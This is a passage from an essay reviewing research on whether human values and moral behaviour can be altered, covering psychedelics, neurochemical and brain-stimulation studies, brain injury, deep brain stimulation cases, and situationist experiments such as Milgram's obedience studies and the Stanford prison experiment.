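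Later work gives less reason to be confident that psilocybin increases openness. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* points out that MacLean's analysis pooled two trials, and that the original one had found no significant change in openness. Another trial from the same group found no increase a month after psilocybin. In the depression trial, openness rose slightly more with escitalopram (0.28) than with psilocybin (0.23), according to *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*. Perhaps people become more open when their depression lifts, whatever the treatment.

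One of the best recent trials separates personality from what people say they care about. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, gave 89 healthy people a placebo, 10 mg of psilocybin or 25 mg. Neither dose changed any of the five traits compared with the placebo. The researchers also asked people how much their values had changed since the session, on a scale from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). These were the average answers after 85 days:

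| Reported change | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Religiousness | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

People who took psilocybin thought they cared more about others and accepted themselves more, but didn't think they had become more religious. It's less clear that they had changed as much as they thought. The same trial measured empathy and social responsibility before and after the session and found no difference between the groups. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues also think it very likely that participants could tell whether they had taken psilocybin. Someone who had heard that the drug makes people kinder might report becoming kinder because they expected to.

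*Psychedelic researchers' own experiences of psychedelic substances* found that researchers who had used classic psychedelics were more optimistic about the drugs' power to transform society and answer philosophical questions. Their hopes are a good reason to prefer measures that neither staff nor participants can easily influence, though this optimism doesn't make the researchers' results wrong.

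Research on religious conversion makes a similar distinction between traits and priorities. In their 1999 review, *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Raymond Paloutzian, James Richardson and Lewis Rambo concluded that conversion has little effect on basic traits but can profoundly change people's goals, attitudes, behavior, identity and sense of what life means. An anxious, talkative accountant who converts will probably still be anxious and talkative, but she may leave her firm to run a shelter.

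William Miller and Janet C'de Baca found large reported changes of this kind in *Quantum Change* (2001), a study of 55 people who had been through a sudden personal transformation, religious or not. On average, the men recalled ranking wealth as their highest value beforehand and spirituality as their highest afterward. Like the survey of former nonbelievers, the study relies on people's memories of their earlier selves.

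Sometimes the change may be a return to values a person already had. One participant in a trial of psilocybin for quitting smoking, quoted in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, said, "I don't think I changed my values, just remembered more of them". This resembles James's picture of ideas moving from the edge of the mind to the center. This kind of change also makes corruption harder to detect, because a person whose priorities have been reordered can honestly say they are all her own.

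Conduct is the hardest to measure and has the least evidence. NPR's *Researchers gave psychedelic drugs to clergy across religions* (2025) reported that some of the clergy changed careers after the study, but clergy who volunteer for such a study may already be restless. *Exploring self-reported health behavior change following naturalistic psychedelic use* found that people reported healthier habits after taking psychedelics, and more so if they had set a clear intention beforehand. Some of them probably already wanted to change and used the experience to help them.

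### How psychedelics might loosen beliefs

*REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) proposes an explanation for how one dose could have lasting effects. REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". It builds on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report. In this theory, higher levels of the brain hold broad assumptions, including a person's sense of who they are, and send predictions down to lower levels. The lower levels send back errors, which are the differences between what the brain predicted and what arrived. These errors revise the assumptions, but only slightly if the brain holds them with great confidence.

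The technical name for this confidence is precision. A simple version of the arithmetic treats a belief as a number $b$ with precision $p_b$, and new evidence as a number $e$ with precision $p_e$. The revised belief is a weighted average:

$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{p_b\, b + p_e\, e}{p_b + p_e}$$

If $p_b$ is 9 and $p_e$ is 1, the belief moves a tenth of the way toward the evidence. If a drug lowers $p_b$ to 1, the same evidence moves it halfway.

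In the REBUS model, psychedelics do this by stimulating 5-HT2A serotonin receptors on brain cells thought to carry the high-level assumptions. Signals that those assumptions would normally suppress can then reach the higher levels and revise the assumptions. As the drug wears off, confidence returns, perhaps in somewhat different beliefs. Carhart-Harris and Friston compare the process to annealing, which means heating metal so that its structure can rearrange, then letting it cool.

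Nothing in this account makes the new beliefs more accurate. The weighted average moves toward $e$ whether $e$ is a truth the person has been avoiding or a suggestion from the leader of a ceremony. Carhart-Harris and Friston use the same mechanism to explain insight, suggestibility, magical thinking and paranoia. They stress that therapy needs good intentions, care and a suitable setting, so whether the revision is for the better depends in large part on factors other than the drug.

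The psychological evidence for the model is still slight. In *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) asked 11 healthy people to rate their confidence in beliefs about themselves that they had named in advance. Average confidence in negative beliefs fell from 72 points before a 25 mg dose to 57 during its effects, which wasn't a statistically significant change. Four weeks later it was 50, a significant drop from the original 72. Confidence in positive beliefs rose from 84 to 89 over the same period. People whose negative beliefs weakened most also gained most in well-being. These results fit the idea that beliefs loosen first and are revised later, but eleven people are too few to establish it, and all of them took the drug in a supportive setting.

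People in the ceremony study changed their beliefs in more than one direction. Many firm materialists gave up materialism, as the model would predict, and 37% of firm dualists, who think that mind and matter are separate, also moved to a mixed view or none. But people who had been unsure about panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind, tended to become convinced of it, so loosening one belief can make it easier to form a firm new one.

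### When the feeling of insight is false

A sudden feeling of insight is often a useful signal, because people who solve a puzzle in a flash are usually right. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) tested whether the feeling could transfer to something unrelated. They showed 300 people true and false claims, each with one word scrambled, and asked them to unscramble the word and then judge the claim. People rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, especially if the answer had come with an "aha", even when the claims were false. Solving the anagram gave them no evidence for the claim, but the feeling of getting something right still made the claim seem truer.

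Hugh McGovern and colleagues (2024) applied this to drugs in *An integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics*. They suggested that weakened assumptions let the mind form unusual connections, and that the drug also makes those connections feel like discoveries. People may then keep the new belief because they remember how certain it felt. The anagram experiment showed that the feeling of discovery can mislead people, but its participants were sober, so it doesn't show how often this happens on psychedelics.

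*Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms* found that delusional thinking fell in the two weeks after people took a psychedelic and was still lower at four weeks, which is some evidence against a general slide into delusion. Greater lifetime use was weakly associated with more delusional thinking at the start, but this may only reflect who chooses to use the drugs often. A scale of delusions might also miss other kinds of harm. *Navigating groundlessness* reports interviews with people who suffered lasting distress when an experience undermined their view of reality.

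The clergy study comes close to testing whether the opposite influence would have worked just as well. Its participants came from religions that disagree about God and salvation, but they took the same drug, and as a group their attitudes toward their own religion improved. If a rabbi and a priest each return surer of their own tradition, the experience can't be good evidence for all the teachings of both traditions. It might still have shown them something the traditions share, such as the value of attention or compassion.

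How well people can check an insight depends on what it's about. A woman who comes out of a session no longer believing that everyone despises her can ask her friends and watch how they treat her over the following months. If she comes out believing that rocks are conscious, she has very little evidence except how certain it felt. A new conviction that her career doesn't matter falls in between. She could take a long leave before resigning and see whether she still thinks so at the end of it.

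## Drugs, brain injury and brain stimulation

People who change their minds after taking psilocybin can usually describe an experience that changed them. Ordinary antidepressants and magnetic brain stimulation provide neither an experience of that kind nor an argument. If they can still alter what people judge to be right, or how much people will give up for a stranger, then moral judgment depends partly on things that have nothing to do with reasons. How worrying this is depends on what changed, and several of the best-known experiments seem to have changed something other than values.

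### Serotonin, dopamine and the price of pain

The psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that boosts the brain chemical serotonin, and compared its effects with those of a placebo and a second drug. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), they report that volunteers judged dilemmas such as whether to kill one innocent person to save five. Those on citalopram were more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Those on citalopram rejected fewer unfair offers. Crockett's team thought both results came from a stronger reluctance to harm others, since rejecting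 an offer costs the other player money.

Philosophers disagreed about whether this would be an improvement. John Harris and Sarah Chan worried that people who took such a drug might fail to act like Jasper Schuringa, the airline passenger who overpowered a terrorist on Flight 253. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the evidence came from hypothetical cases of harming innocent people, while Schuringa faced no dilemma. The other passengers held back because they were afraid, not because they thought it would be wrong to stop the man.

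A later experiment used real pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 people either citalopram or a placebo, and gave another 86 either levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, or a placebo. Each person made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks. The shocks would go either to them or to an anonymous stranger, and the researchers carried out one of the choices at the end. Leaving out an adjustment for losses, they modeled each choice as

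$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

where $\Delta V$ is the appeal of switching to the other option, $\Delta m$ is the extra money it brings, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks, and $\kappa$ is how much the person minds them. Someone with a $\kappa$ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit. The two options are equally appealing when the money per shock equals $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, which works as a price.

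People on the placebo wanted about 35 pence for each shock to themselves and 44 pence for each shock to the stranger. Those on citalopram wanted 60 and 73 pence, and they gave the stranger about 35 fewer shocks over the whole experiment. Levodopa had a weaker effect. People usually want more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves, but those on levodopa showed no significant difference, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on the placebo.

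A single dose of citalopram therefore raised the price people put on a stranger's pain by about two thirds. But it raised the price they put on their own pain just as much, so it didn't make them care more about others relative to themselves. It may have made them more cautious about anything unpleasant. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a similar hypothesis, that serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something bad. It's also doubtful that the participants had a settled price for the drug to change, because few people have ever considered what price they would put on a stranger's electric shock.

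### The trouble with oxytocin

Research on oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, shows why one striking experiment isn't enough evidence. In 2005 a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that a nasal spray of oxytocin made people entrust more money to strangers. Fehr later joined a much larger replication, which found no effect when the players had a little contact with each other first. Charlotte Kroll and colleagues then tested another 211 people and combined their data with data from 321 people in that replication. Any effect in the combined data was too small to interest most laboratories, and people who were less trusting to begin with didn't respond differently from others.

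In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues acknowledge that small samples, failed replications and hypotheses invented after the results were known had made the field's findings unclear. Their study, with Fehr as a co-author, tested a prediction made in advance. They recruited 359 men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire. Those who received oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money than those who received a placebo, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*. This is much better evidence than the original experiment, though it is hard to reconcile with Kroll's finding about less trusting people. The strict anonymity of the new study may explain the difference.

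In another recent experiment, oxytocin increased donations from men who had had difficult childhoods and reduced donations from men who had not (Dolan, 2026, *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity*). If that holds up, giving oxytocin to a whole population would make some people less generous, so nobody could use it to make everyone kinder.

### Magnets and electric currents

In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to interfere briefly with an area above and behind the right ear that is very active when people think about what others believe or intend. Volunteers rated actions from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In one story, a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge he knows is unsafe, and she gets across unharmed. People rated failed attempts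 to harm as more permissible after pulses to this area than after pulses to a control area. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, said in MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* that the pulses bias people's judgments but don't completely reverse them.

The volunteers' values may not have changed. The pulses seem to have made it harder for them to take account of what the man was thinking, and anyone who overlooks that will judge him less harshly, whatever their values. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016) note in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* that stimulating this area mainly affects judgments of attempted harm in some studies and judgments of accidents in others.

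In *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013) passed a weak current through the right lateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, while volunteers shared money with a partner. Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms* gives the amounts. People normally handed over 10–25% when the partner couldn't punish them and 40–50% when the partner could. Under the threat of punishment, a current that excites the area raised these payments by 33.5%, and one that dampens it lowered them by 22.7%. Without the threat, the effects were reversed. Ruff said that the stimulation makes people respond more to the threat of punishment, rather than making them "better people".

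The title of Bownds's (2013) blog post about this experiment, *Our sense of fairness changes with weak electric stimulation*, is misleading. The abstract it quotes reports that stimulation changed how closely people followed the fairness norm but not their beliefs about what fairness required.

Following a norm more closely isn't always a moral improvement either. In *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018) gave people explicit rules for dividing money. Dampening the same prefrontal area made people more obedient, even to rules that cost another person money.

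The most direct recent attempt to increase altruism had a small effect. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026) used alternating currents to synchronize fast rhythms in a frontal and a parietal region of the brain. Their 44 participants chose the more generous of two ways to split money 16% of the time under this stimulation, 15% under sham stimulation and 14% under a slower rhythm. The differences were significant on one-tailed tests. A rise of one or two percentage points is hard to call substantial, although the paper describes altruism as "substantially enhanced". Trials of steady currents have had mixed results, but on average exciting the targeted area increases helpful or generous behavior by about 0.27 standard deviations.

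### When the damage is permanent

Brain injuries can have larger effects. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six patients who had suffered damage in adulthood to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that is important for social emotions. The patients generally had normal intelligence but felt much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than other people. The study compared the six with twelve patients who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people.

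The three groups gave similar answers to dilemmas that aroused little emotion. But the prefrontal patients were more willing to approve of harming someone directly, such as by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five people. Their odds of approving were 2.8 times those of the healthy group, and 4.7 times in the hardest cases, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. Yet all six refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the trouble of raising it. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two other studies in which patients with similar damage were unusually willing to harm one person for the benefit of more.

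Koenigs and colleagues suggest that these patients still know the rules against harming people and in favor of saving lives, but lack the feeling that usually helps settle a conflict between them. This bears on Dai's idea that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, because when one fails, the other can keep working without any sign of trouble and reach different conclusions. Other injuries shift judgments the opposite way. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is crucial for memory, were less willing than healthy people to sacrifice one person for several, and had stronger emotional reactions to the dilemmas.

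The prefrontal patients had not become consistent utilitarians, always aiming for the greatest total benefit. In the ultimatum game, patients with this kind of damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, giving up free money apparently out of anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the game involved real money, whereas the dilemmas only asked what someone ought to do. Nobody knows how the patients would act if they faced such a dilemma in real life.

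The effects also depend on age at injury. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to this region before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behavior that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. The region may be needed more for acquiring values than for remembering them.

### Patients whose lives changed

Clinical cases come closer to showing a change in values, because they involve months of real behavior. Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that mimic dopamine. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. In a 2010 study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found at least one such problem in 17.1% of those taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. The patients weren't randomly assigned to the drugs, but the problems often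 fade when doctors reduce the dose, which suggests the drugs cause many of them.

The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a more striking case in 2003. A 40-year-old teacher began secretly collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter, though he had no known history of such behavior. The night before his sentencing, he went to a hospital with a headache, and doctors found a large tumor in the right orbitofrontal region, above the eyes. After surgeons removed it, the urges disappeared and he eventually went home. Within a year he had started collecting pornography again, and a scan showed that the tumor had grown back. A second operation ended the behavior.

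Because the tumor and the behavior matched repeatedly, this is unusually strong evidence for a single case. But the man told his doctors that he had known his conduct was wrong, and he had been interested in adult pornography since his teens. The tumor may have weakened his self-control, or created a new desire, without changing what he believed was right. Many people who gamble compulsively are also ashamed of it and hide it from their families. An AI that inferred such people's values from their behavior would be badly wrong, and it might do better by asking them.

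### Approval that depends on a switch

Asking a patient whether her changed values are her own doesn't always settle the matter, because her answer can depend on whether the treatment is active. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes inside the brain and doctors adjust the current from outside. Suppose a woman with such a device becomes bold, sociable and careless with money. She says she is finally herself while the device is on, but when it is off she says the person who spent her savings wasn't her.

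Unlike Paul's vampires, this woman could go back, so her doctors could turn the device off and on and ask her each time which state she approved of. If she approves only of the state she is in, they will get the same two answers however often they ask. Adding up her approval hour by hour would favor whichever setting the doctors kept her on longer, just as that method favored Bob the conspiracy theorist.

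A better way to decide is to compare how well she can judge in each state, including whether she can describe both lives accurately and understand what the spending will cost her. Someone in a manic state often can't. But the untreated state isn't always more trustworthy, because severe depression can also distort judgment, and treatment may correct this. If she understands her situation equally well in both states, there may be no good reason to call either one corrupt.

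Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a real dilemma of this kind in 2004. Stimulation relieved a 62-year-old Dutch man's Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Turning it down restored his judgment but left him so disabled that he needed nursing care. While his judgment was sound, he chose to have the stimulation turned back up and to live in a psychiatric hospital. He knew this would make him less able to decide for himself, but he accepted it because he would be able to move. Such cases don't show how common the problem is, and Frederic Gilbert and colleagues have argued that fears of personality change from deep brain stimulation go beyond the evidence.

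### How much physical change can prove

Everything people think depends on their brains, including conclusions they reach by careful argument, and a good lecture changes the brain too. So the fact that a drug or an injury can alter moral judgment proves little by itself about whether that judgment can be trusted. If a calculator gives wrong answers when wet, that is no reason to distrust it when it is dry. The teacher's surgery also changed him by purely physical means, without giving him reasons, and it restored conduct that he and everyone around him preferred.

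The case for fragility would be stronger if small, common causes greatly changed people's values in ways they later rejected. Citalopram, a widely used medicine, is the closest example of a small, common cause with a large effect, since one dose nearly doubled the price people put on a shock. But the study measured one kind of choice on one day, which is weak evidence about anyone's values. Years of treatment may also affect the brain differently from a single dose. A simple follow-up would be to show people their choices a week later and ask whether they still agreed with them.

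The direction of the change is even less clear. Citalopram made people more reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several, prefrontal damage made them more willing, and the effects of stimulating a single area depended on whether anyone could be punished. These findings show no general shift toward selfishness or cruelty. But someone who learned which intervention produced which change could choose the direction.

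Crockett's experiment gives more support to another part of Dai's argument, that people can't reliably notice when something distorts their judgment. The volunteers rated their feelings on 16 scales before and after the task, and neither drug significantly changed any of the ratings once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. A volunteer who demanded 73 pence for each shock to a stranger probably didn't know that she might have accepted 44 pence without the drug.

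## Whether circumstances override character

Even finding a dime may change how people treat a stranger. In 1972 the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some pay phones but not others. As each caller walked away, a woman working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers in their path. Of the 16 callers who had found a dime, 14 stopped to help her, compared with only one of the 25 who hadn't.

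*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) uses this experiment to introduce situationism, the view that circumstances explain moral behavior better than stable character traits do. Doris imagines Jeff, a greedy property dealer, and Nina, an activist who takes in stray cats. Most people would expect Nina to help with the papers and Jeff to walk past. Going by Isen and Levin's numbers, knowing which of them had found a dime would predict who helps better than knowing their characters.

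The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further than Doris. According to the abstract of his 1999 article, reproduced on PhilArchive, there is no evidence that people have character traits in the sense that matters to ethics. Doris allows for "local" traits, such as being helpful after finding a dime, but thinks they are narrow and don't fit together, so a person may be honest at work and dishonest at home. He accepts that some people may have a broad, dependable virtue, but thinks they are much rarer than we suppose, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lack of Character*.

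Doris accepts that people usually behave in regular ways, but he suspects that much of this regularity comes from their surroundings, since most people encounter a fairly small range of situations. A cashier who has never stolen may have worked only in shops where someone counts the money every night. If Doris is right, a good record in familiar conditions is weak evidence of how someone will act in unfamiliar ones, which is close to what Dai feared about values.

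### The experiments and what became of them

The dime result has not held up well. Gayle Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated the phone-booth experiment in 1974 and found no effect. *Feeling Good and Helping* reports two more studies in which a small reward made no difference to later helping. Levin and Isen had also reported that finding a dime made people more likely to mail a lost letter, but Weyant and Clark (1976) couldn't reproduce this, according to *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications. Good moods may still make people somewhat more helpful. In a 1997 study by Robert Baron, between 45% and 61% of shoppers helped a stranger near sweet-smelling shops such as bakeries, compared with 12.5% to 25% elsewhere in the mall. That difference is sizable, but much smaller than the jump from 4% to 88% in the original dime study.

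Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates, and then walk to another building to record it. An assistant told some students that they were late, some that they were just on time, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Several students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over him. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those on time and 10% of those who were late.

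The study had only 40 students. Judging by the percentages, just ten of them were in the late group, and one of those ten helped. The small sample also makes it hard to interpret the other well-known result, that the topic of the talk made no difference. Of the students about to discuss the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. That gap wasn't statistically significant, but with so few students it could easily be real.

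Stanley Milgram ran much larger experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, telling volunteers that they were helping with a study of memory. The volunteer, as "teacher", gave a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for each mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteer heard him cry out and demand to be released. Whenever the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four set phrases. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts. Other people, given only a description of the experiment, predicted that at most 1% or 2% would.

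Milgram ran more than twenty versions, and results varied enormously. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, covering 740 people, and found that 43.6% reached 450 volts overall. These are some of the versions:

| What was different | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch | 37 of 40 |
| The volunteer had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
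| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The learner was the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| The volunteer chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Circumstances mattered a great deal, but most of them were not as trivial as a dime. It's reasonable to take other people's refusal as a sign that something is wrong, and most people think they owe more to a friend than to a stranger. The change most like the dime was a move from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 obeyed. The combined analysis found eight factors that mattered, and the setting wasn't one of them.

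Recent replications stop early for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger (2009) ended the experiment after the 150-volt shock, when the learner first demands to be let out, and found that 70% of people were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% at the same point in Milgram's version. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 Polish volunteers pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Among people who had first taught the learner the material, 31 of 40 did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These studies make it hard to dismiss Milgram's results as a product of 1960s America, though nobody can be sure how many volunteers would have gone on to 450 volts.

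Researchers agree less about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they stopped seeing themselves as responsible and became instruments of the experimenter. *Questioning authority*, by Alexander Haslam, Reicher and Birney, argues that participants were "engaged followers" who believed in the research. Its best evidence is that "The experiment requires that you continue" was the most effective of the experimenter's phrases, while the one direct order, "You have no choice, you must continue", was the least effective.

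Grzyb and Dolinski offer another explanation, that the order failed because it broke an earlier promise that volunteers could leave whenever they liked. They also cite a study in which people were just as obedient when they thought the research was a commercial marketing test. In Birney, Reicher and colleagues' *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), people completed more of a harmful online task when they thought it was for neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study didn't repeat the result. According to The Psychologist, interviews recorded straight after Milgram's sessions suggest that the truth is more complicated than either account. Many people said they had trusted the experimenter not to let anyone come to serious harm, which Haslam and Reicher, in *A truth that does not always speak its name*, count in favor of their own view. Anyone who really had that trust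 was mistaken about the facts but may have had good values.

The Stanford prison experiment has held up worst. In August 1971, Philip Zimbardo's team randomly assigned 24 healthy male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Some guards became so cruel that Zimbardo ended the two-week experiment after six days. For decades, textbooks presented this as proof that the role alone had changed them. But Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in the experiment's archive that the staff had told the guards what results they wanted and suggested ways to humiliate the prisoners. In one recording, the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Even with this coaching, only about a third of the guards were cruel, so men in the same situation behaved very differently. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that circumstances override character, though this leaves open how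 holding power affects people.

Research on bystanders began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which newspapers said 38 people had watched without helping. Manning and colleagues argue in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* that this story needs correcting. But they say the effect it inspired psychologists to look for, that people are less likely to help when others are present, is one of the most reproducible in their field. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

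Street cameras give a more encouraging picture. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in the Netherlands, Britain and South Africa and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. The two findings are compatible. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is

$$1-(1-0.31)^5 \approx 0.84$$

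which is almost the same as for one person alone. Each bystander may be less dependable in a crowd even though the victim is just as likely to get help.

### What a correlation of 0.3 can predict

*Character and Situation* (2017) points out that most of these experiments observed each person only once, so they can't show whether anyone behaves consistently. It argues that measuring character requires observing the same people repeatedly. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren repeated chances to lie, cheat and steal. A child who was honest on one test was only slightly more likely than others to be honest on the next. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies of many traits and concluded that correlations between people's behavior in different situations rarely exceeded about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

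A correlation of 0.3 predicts a single act only weakly. If honesty scores follow the usual bell curve, someone who is more honest than average in one situation has about a 60% chance of being more honest than average in another, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Averages are much more predictable, because the accidents of particular days tend to cancel out. If the correlation between any two situations is $r$, then the correlation between a person's average over $n$ situations and their average over another $n$ is

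$$R_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r=0.3$, this gives $3/3.7 \approx 0.81$ for ten situations and $6/6.7 \approx 0.90$ for twenty. A manager who has watched her cashiers handle money on twenty varied occasions can predict fairly well who will be more honest over the next twenty. The psychologist Seymour Epstein used this kind of reasoning in 1979 to defend personality traits.

But the manager may want to know what one cashier will do tonight, alone with an open safe. A similar formula gives the correlation between an average over $n$ situations and conduct in a single new one:

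| Situations observed | Correlation with an equally long new average | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The last column can never rise above 0.55, however long she watches. Both sides are therefore partly right. Character shows up clearly over a year, but, as Doris insists, it doesn't support confident predictions about particular acts. The formulas also assume that new situations are as closely related to old ones as the old ones are to each other. Nobody has measured the correlation for a cashier who suddenly controls a billion dollars.

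Circumstances don't predict single acts very well either. In the seminary study, hurry had a correlation of 0.37 with whether a student helped. David Funder and Daniel Ozer pointed out in 1983 that several of the most famous situational effects are about this size. Results of nearly equal strength can sound dramatic when reported as "63% against 10%" and feeble when reported as "a correlation of 0.3".

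### Whether the experiments measured character

In *Errors about errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the data for the sake of argument but denies that the experiments adequately test for a trait. One of his objections is that the person tested may not see the situation as the researcher does. Hartshorne and May counted a child as dishonest for pocketing loose change left on a table, but a child who believes in "finders keepers" might take it and still scrupulously avoid anything she regards as stealing. A fair test would use clear cases that the child and the researcher understand the same way.

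Rachana Kamtekar and Julia Annas object to the idea of character behind the research, which treats a virtue as a habit of producing one kind of behavior. On their view, a virtue involves judging what matters most in each situation and acting for good reasons, so an honest or kind person may act differently on different occasions. Darley and Batson's own explanation of their results fits this view. The late students were hurrying because someone was depending on them, and the psychologists concluded that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why they didn't stop.

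Doris answers the suggestion that virtue lies mainly in how a person sees a situation by pointing out that some of the hurried students realized only afterward that the man might have needed help. Haste seems to have affected their perception as well as their actions. In a 2010 chapter, Maria Merritt, Doris and Harman extended this point to practical reasoning, arguing that automatic mental processes often lead people away from the moral commitments they would endorse on reflection. If so, better reasoning can't fully protect people from their circumstances, because circumstances influence the reasoning too.

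Others reply that virtue is real but rare. Michael DePaul suggests that the experiments found roughly what Plato would have predicted. *Character and Situation* uses Aristotle's account of character to explain why. Suppose a gas pump starts giving out free fuel by mistake. A virtuous driver reports it without much struggle, and a vicious one fills his tank without guilt. Drivers between these two know they should report it but want the fuel, and a bad mood or an unfair bill that morning might decide what they do. An experiment that changes people's moods would mostly affect what this middle group does and reveal little about the rest.

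Doris concedes that the experiments can't rule out a few exemplary people, but he asks what use that ideal is to everyone else, since much of the appeal of virtue ethics was that ordinary people could hope to become virtuous. His question matters even more for plans that rely on human judgment. If an AI answers to millions of people, or to whoever happens to run a company, we can't assume those people will be among the exemplary few.

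In *Character Traits, Social Psychology and Impediments to Helping Behavior*, Miller (2010) takes a position between the two sides. He thinks many people have a quite general disposition to help, but that it is usually inactive until something like guilt, embarrassment, empathy or a good mood triggers it. In one experiment, psychology students listened to an interview with a classmate who had broken both legs. Of those asked to listen objectively, 33% offered to help her catch up, compared with 71% of those asked to imagine how she felt. A truly compassionate person wouldn't need the prompt, so Miller doesn't count this disposition as a virtue. His view fits the evidence better than Harman's because it explains why circumstances have such large effects without treating people as interchangeable.

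### Acting against one's values and changing them

An example from Doris shows how limited the situationist argument is. A colleague with whom you have been flirting invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. Doris advises you to decline, because good food and wine may overcome your resolve. He adds that you should doubt whether you would stay faithful that evening, but needn't doubt that you sincerely value fidelity. If you go and are unfaithful, you will have failed by your own standards, but your values may not have changed.

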